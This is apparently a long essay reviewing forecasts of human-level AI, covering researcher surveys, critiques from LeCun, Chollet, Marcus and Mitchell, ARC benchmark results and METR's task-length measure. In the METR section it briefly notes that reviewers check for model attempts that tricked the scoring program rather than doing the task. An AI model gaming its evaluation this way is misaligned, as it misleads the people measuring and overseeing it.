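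The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. About one in six respondents said the chance would never reach 90%, and the medians exclude those answers.

Müller and Bostrom had combined very different groups. Their 170 respondents included 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, whose median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The overall median of 2040 therefore depended partly on how many AGI conference attendees were in the sample.

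Later surveys instead drew on researchers who had published at leading conferences. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began the longest-running series in 2016 by surveying authors from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The team replaced the earlier standard of "most professions" with a stricter one, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be able to do every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected it in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Both groups published at the same conferences, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

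*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of researchers who had published at the same two conferences. New respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching an easier milestone by 2060, one that allows machines to fail at almost a tenth of tasks. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more doubtful, but it gives no sign that three more years of deep learning had shortened their timelines.

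AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023, after GPT-4.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Main milestone | 50% date | 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013 | 170 | 31% | Most professions | 2040 | Not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019, new respondents | 524 in the whole survey | 17% | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | Not asked |
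| 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |

### The change between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to about 37. If the wait had stayed at 45 years, the date would have moved to 2067. The nearly unchanged date suggests that progress was about as fast as researchers had expected.

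Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. A change in who replied is unlikely to explain the shift. AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues gave similar answers. The definition of HLMI stayed the same. AI Impacts asked the question in two formats, and the typical wait in each was shorter than the combined figure for 2022. Among people asked to name a number of years, the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) also fell, from 100 years in 2016 to 70 in 2023.

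Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Most of the tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates could not move much earlier. Still, the 11 later dates suggest that researchers had not decided that everything would happen sooner. The share of respondents who gave the argument for an intelligence explosion more than a 60% chance of being broadly correct was 29% in both 2016 and 2023.

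Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If ten years had covered a third of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI. This projection may be too long, because 60% of respondents thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, or too short, because HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, including the slowest.

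The surveys therefore show that far more researchers than a few famous ones changed their views in 2023. The thousands of responses do not amount to as many independent reasons for the change, since most respondents had seen the same chatbots.

### Results from December 2024 and March 2025

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

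The surveyed researchers still did not expect AI to solve major open problems in mathematics soon. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. The date was slightly later than in the 2023 survey, which had put the same kind of milestone 27 years away, or about 2050, even though a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

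According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A median of 2054 leaves half of the probability for earlier years, so an early success does not refute the forecast. But if a forecaster spread that half evenly over the 30 years, the first two years would get only about 3%, so the typical respondent probably considered a result that soon very unlikely.

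A survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025 asked whether scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities.

Voss presents this alongside a forecaster's move to a later date, but the AAAI question was about method, not timing. A researcher who thinks current approaches will fail can still expect AGI soon if they expect new ideas to arrive quickly, which was roughly Bengio's position in 2023. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. By March 2025, developers had started adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to text prediction, which some respondents may have counted as scaling a current approach and others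 as a new approach.

### Tasks and occupations

Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Because occupations are made up of tasks, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, but respondents judged it less likely.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Two random groups of several hundred researchers should hold nearly the same beliefs on average, so the difference between their answers must come from the questions.

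One difference is that the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. That cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. The average curve gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. If HLMI has at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2051 without a major disruption, then the chance of FAOL by 2051 must be at least half the chance of avoiding such a disruption. For the chance of FAOL to be as low as 20%, respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption by 2051 at 60% or more, which few of them are likely to have believed.

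The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating a date for full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job will probably give a late date. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) didn't prompt people to think of the hardest task, and many may not have done so. If so, the FAOL date is the more careful answer. But asking for the last occupation may also lead people to concentrate on unusual jobs and exaggerate how hard they are to automate.

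Half of the respondents were asked for years and the other half for probabilities, and this difference in format had a separate effect. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

| Milestone | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
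| FAOL | 50% within 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

The two effects add together. The median respondent in one group gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years, while the median in another group was a 10% chance of doing every occupation within 50 years.

Most respondents probably had no settled forecast and worked one out on the spot, influenced by how the question was asked. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, though he still thinks it useful to combine the answers. This problem makes the forecast dates less reliable than the changes between surveys. If a question's wording made answers thirty years too late in both 2022 and 2023, the dates would be wrong, but a shift to earlier dates between the two surveys would still show that researchers' forecasts had moved closer.

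### From individual answers to one date

In the gamma distribution that AI Impacts fitted to each person's three points, the probability of arrival around t years after the survey is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t / θ)

The number k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over time. For each person, a computer fitted the curve to the three points by choosing the k and θ that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the person gave and those on the curve.

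A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. The fitting method gives an error of ten percentage points the same weight everywhere, although moving from 90% to near certainty is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

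AI Impacts then combined the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If three people gave HLMI a 95%, 40% and 15% chance of arriving by 2047, the mean would be 50%, so 2047 would be the group's 50% date. The median would be 40%, so an analyst who used medians would report a later date from the same answers.

Other kinds of average have worse problems. A few respondents entered enormous numbers of years, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Averaging the probabilities avoids this, but the result is barely affected by differences between very low answers. Answers of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and answers of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, although 0.1% is ten times lower than 1%. An analyst could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. But then a single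 answer of 0% reduces the whole group's forecast to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski used medians and flexible curves. He also combined the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) with equal weight, because he considered them two versions of the same question.

| Answers and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
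|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated date for FAOL is 2110, while Grace and colleagues published 2116. His other changes hardly move the 50% date of either milestone, so most of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from including the FAOL answers. The other changes have more effect on the early part of the curve. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence that the two sets of answers should be combined. The 2073 date is therefore no more official than 2047, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the FAOL answers are included, a choice that most readers never see.

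AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, so these dates reach many people. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL), and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

A single date also hides how much the respondents disagreed. In the combined forecast, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues drew around their average curve shows only how precisely they measured the average. It became narrower in 2023 because more people replied, not because their views had converged.

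### Who replies

AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 researchers in 2023, and 85% of them did not reply. This matters if their views differ from the respondents' views. If half of the respondents expected HLMI by a certain year but only 30% of the others did, the true share among all the researchers would be 33%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists an excess of optimists about the field as a possible bias of such surveys.

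AI Impacts first ran a trial in which it offered payment to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. Based on the response rates, it then offered everyone $50, which should help to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. The team could compare groups only on facts it could find without a reply, such as seniority, so it could not check whether people who expect AGI soon were more likely to answer.

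Conference authors also differ as a population from the people who build the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies, conducted in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed on when, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers may have seen systems that outsiders have not, but they work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress. Neither group has special training in forecasting, and a larger sample would not make up for that.

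## 2022 to 2026: the argument that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

Researchers who said in the 2025 AAAI survey that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve AGI did not have to explain why, but the best-known critics of large language models have given detailed reasons. Yann LeCun argues that the models' errors accumulate and that text contains too little about the physical world. François Chollet, who wrote the deep learning library Keras, argues that the models have many skills but are poor at learning new ones. Others argue that a model trained on human writing cannot surpass the people who wrote it.

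These arguments are about one way of building AI, not whether human-level AI is possible. They imply that language models will fail at particular things, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check many of those predictions.

### Compounding errors

LeCun presented this argument in talks in early 2023. A language model bases each new token on the ones before. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

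(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token answers and averages one error per answer, but makes all its errors in the 5% of answers where it has misunderstood the question, at 20 errors each. The error rate is still 0.1% per token, yet 95% of the answers are correct.

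Correction matters even more. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a 5% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the mistake. In the long run, it spends this share of its time in error:

e / (e + c) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

Here c is the chance of a repair. The share stays at about 2% however long the answer is.

In 2023 the evidence mostly favoured LeCun. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, but almost none of those with much longer numbers. When Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without outside help, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% because it introduced more errors than it corrected.

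Reinforcement learning changed this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model began to stop, re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models make more errors once their input contains their own earlier mistakes, which is worse than LeCun had assumed. Models trained to reason step by step did not have this problem.

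An outside program that can recognise a correct answer also helps. If each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 99% of the time. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines. With an uncorrected error rate of 0.1% per line, the chance of getting every line right would be about 1 in 10⁷³⁸⁷, so LeCun's formula does not describe systems that can check their work.

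The argument may still apply to some work that nobody can check until it is too late to fix mistakes. An agent that emails the wrong customer cannot take the message back, and a mistaken assumption at the start of a business plan may go unnoticed for a year.

### LeCun's data argument

LeCun's other argument compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a small child takes in by sight. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports the version he gave in a November 2026 interview. The largest models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves.

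- Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes
- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

The child has therefore received slightly more data in four years. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The amounts are nearly equal, so the argument must also depend on what the data contain, and bytes are a poor measure of that. One moment of vision is almost the same as the next, which is why engineers can compress video a hundredfold with little visible loss. LeCun has replied that this redundancy is useful, because a system can learn by predicting one part of a scene from another. That is a good reason to train on video, but the byte count still does not measure how much the child has learned.

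Children born blind are a more serious problem for the argument. They receive no visual data, yet blindness alone does not stop them from reaching normal adult intelligence. The 115 terabytes of visual data therefore cannot be necessary, though physical experience may still be, since blind children hear, touch and move.

LeCun's conclusion applies only to models trained solely on text. Developers now train leading models on images as well, so those models could still reach human-level intelligence even if he is right.

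One of his examples has failed. In a January 2022 interview, he said everyone knows that if someone pushes a table, an object on it will move too, but no text explains this. He predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions easily the next year. Text evidently contains enough indirect evidence for a model to work out the answer. Using such knowledge in a room is harder, as the tests of Claude models in a simulated robot showed.

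### World models

LeCun wants to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. He left his job as chief AI scientist at Meta to found AMI Labs for this purpose. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that the company raised about $1 billion.

Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In the design LeCun proposed in 2022, an encoder network turns each image into a shorter list of numbers. A predictor network takes that list and a proposed action and predicts the list for the next image. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the one the encoder produces from the actual next image. The encoder can therefore omit the movement of the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car.

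To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. During training, the encoder can learn to give every image the same list, which makes prediction perfect but useless, so designers have to add a rule that prevents this.

Meta tested the approach in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model could then control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the video lasts more than 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, so his method does not yet learn from as little experience as a child does either.

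In his 2026 public statements, LeCun credited language models with more ability than he had in his 2023 argument. Dina reports that at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he called them useful and good with sequences of symbols, but not a route to real intelligence. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October, he said they do well in programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying the same day that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated.

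Those exceptions are large because improving AI is mostly mathematics and software. Someone could therefore accept everything LeCun said in Seoul and still expect AI to surpass human AI researchers early.

LeCun made his one dated prediction in January 2025. He said the language-model approach would last another three to five years, and that within five years nobody sensible would use it as the central part of an AI system. Those periods end between 2028 and 2030. In December 2026, language models were still the central part of the strongest systems.

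### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice data. If one student learns a game in ten lessons and another needs a thousand, they may end up playing equally well, but the first is the better learner. His full definition is mathematical and averages over many tasks. Roughly, it is

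intelligence = skill at unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same rule. For example, the second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with the enclosed areas filled in yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

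| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 75.7%, o3, December 2024 | More than four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.51%, best model at launch | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Eight months |

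Results on the first test supported Chollet's view for years. Models grew enormously between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, but the score rose only from 0% to 5%. The score then jumped with OpenAI's o3, a successor to the reasoning model o1. Chollet predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power, and it scored 3%.

Chollet's view of OpenAI has held up less well. In 2024 he said the company had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can know how the field would have progressed without OpenAI, but within months of his remark, the company's o3 model made the largest advance on his own test.

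Progress on ARC-AGI-2 also came from outside the largest companies. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025, the foundation still thought AGI would need new ideas (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

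ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the AI takes on each level with the number people take when they first see the game. A score of 100% means the AI completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

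In May 2026, two leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The best score rose to 7.78% in July and to 62.7% in September, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

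The same model scored 99.9% on an adapted setup. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of these two features on an earlier model.

The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on it, at 81.2%. The adapted setup better measures what a model can do, because a person playing a game does not forget their reasoning after every move.

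Other setups provide more than memory. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by having older Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. The models' weights did not change, but people supplied the method and deserve part of the credit. Frieder (2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics card, and in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* attributes the result to many separate design and training choices.

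These scores refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations. They do not establish AGI on Chollet's definition, which requires learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The game scores count only the actions taken during play, while Chollet's formula also counts earlier experience, and Astra had far more of that than any human player. Narrow systems can also solve some of the tasks in these tests. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

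In 2025 Chollet shortened his forecast for AGI from ten years to about five, saying that models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them. After Astra's result in September 2026, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his date forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Taken literally, that would cut a remaining wait of four years to two, though he may have meant a smaller change.

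In 2024 Chollet also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether AI can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. If most people also find those tasks hard, an AI's failure on them would not count against AGI by Chollet's standard.

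### Whether human text sets a ceiling

A model trained only to predict what people write can outperform the individuals it imitates, because their mistakes differ. If three people each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2024 by training a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1,500. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, perhaps because their games were less varied.

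Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. An author can multiply two large primes and then print the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying.

Reinforcement learning removes the ceiling more directly, because it does not reward imitation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton agreed that human data alone would not take AI much further, and proposed that AI systems learn from their own experience.

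Critics questioned whether reinforcement learning works the same way in language models. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that 1% to 80% without enabling the model to solve any new problems. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found.

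By November 2026, AI had helped to prove theorems that no human had proved, so the idea that language models can't generally surpass the people they learn from no longer makes sense in mathematics. The limit might still exist in fields where nobody can check the answers. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need simulated physical experience before they start deriving formulas. Nobody can reliably score creative leaps, so it is hard to test this claim or to train models to make such leaps.

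The amount of text is a separate limit. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers could use the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of public text, and would probably run out between 2026 and 2032. Their figure is ten times LeCun's, partly because it counts repeated use of the same text. After running out, developers could no longer improve models simply by adding more text, but they could still use reinforcement learning, which generates new attempts as long as there are problems to solve.

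### Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks recognise patterns well but reason unreliably. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic methods, the rule-based approach of early AI. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), he argued that making models larger would not fix their reasoning. He was badly wrong if he meant that progress would soon slow. The later need for reinforcement learning and outside tools partly supports him if he meant that larger text predictors would not be enough by themselves.

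His dated predictions are easier to score.

| Made | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make foolish errors and invent facts, and will not be AGI | GPT-4's release | Correct |
| January 2025 | There will be no AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
| December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
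| 2022 | AI will manage fewer than three of five listed tasks | End of 2029 | Open |

The ten tasks come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. The machine-checked proofs of the following months make the proof task look much closer. The ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video game task, though the games in that test are very simple.

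Three of the other tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Brundage would lose the bet if AI failed only those three. Marcus could therefore win even if AI matched an educated adult at every mental task, so his winning would not show that AGI had not arrived.

Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra uses symbolic models of the games it plays. His case for symbols looks stronger, but he had expected engineers to have to build symbolic methods into AI, while ARC Prize observed Astra developing its own shorthand. OpenAI has not explained the model in enough detail to settle how much was built in. Marcus said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world work.

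Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former student of Hofstadter, gives no date for human-level AI. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she warned that success on a narrow task is not necessarily a first step towards general intelligence. She also argued that human thought may depend on having a body.

Melanie Mitchell's experiments test whether language models solve problems by general reasoning. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did nearly as well with the shuffled alphabet, but the models did much worse, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar letter sequences.

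In 2023, Mitchell's group found that GPT-4 solved 33% of a set of simple ARC-style puzzles, while people solved 91%. By 2025, o3 could match people's accuracy when it received the grids as text. But when the researchers asked for the rule behind each answer, o3 was more likely than people to give one based on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for colours. This supported Mitchell's warning that a score can overstate understanding. Repeating the checks on the 2026 models would show whether the warning still applies.

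### Robots

The critics' predictions about language and puzzles have been less accurate than their predictions about the physical world. In Seoul, LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 100 million miles by mid-2025, but only in areas the company had prepared for. The comparison is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move, though LeCun would answer that AI lacks this very knowledge.

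Some knowledge of the physical world seems to come from the internet. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a robot controller, RT-2, from a model trained on web text and images. It succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for an earlier controller without that training. This is evidence against a sharp divide between understanding language and understanding the world, although most of the tasks involved moving objects on a table.

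The robot that Astra directed around an unfamiliar kitchen in September 2026 is further evidence, but even success there would not settle the argument. Such robots often use a language model to decide what to do and another network to control the movements, so LeCun could say that the second network does the part he cares about. A better test would put robots based on each approach in homes they have never seen, give them chores they have never practised, and measure how often they finish and how long they take. The November household-task contest was easier, because it took place in simulation and entrants could train on the chores beforehand, yet a top-ten entry still failed to complete most of them.

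## 2025 to 2026: the length of tasks AI can complete, and forecasts built on it

Once models began to solve the ARC tests, each test stopped being useful within months or a couple of years, because nothing can score above 100%. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no fixed maximum. It rates a model by the length of the tasks the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. That length has doubled every few months, and several well-known forecasts of human-level AI extend the trend.

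### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them doing each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Spotting which of several files is a shell script takes a few seconds, and rewriting a financial program to run much faster on a graphics card takes about eight hours.

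METR then connects the model to software that lets it run commands and edit files, and gives it six attempts at each task. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for any in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which (t / h)^b equals 1/4.

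GPT-5's horizons in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread. These figures imply that b is about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Length of task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
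| 40 hours | 9% |

The top and bottom rows are only extrapolations from the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

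Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is LeCun's compounding-error formula with minutes in place of tokens. For GPT-5, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% success rate on eight-hour tasks, while METR's gives 25 minutes and 26%. METR's curve is flatter, as one would expect if length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Models fail at some short tasks, such as simple spatial puzzles, and complete some long ones easily.

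### The trend from 2019 to January 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. If the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

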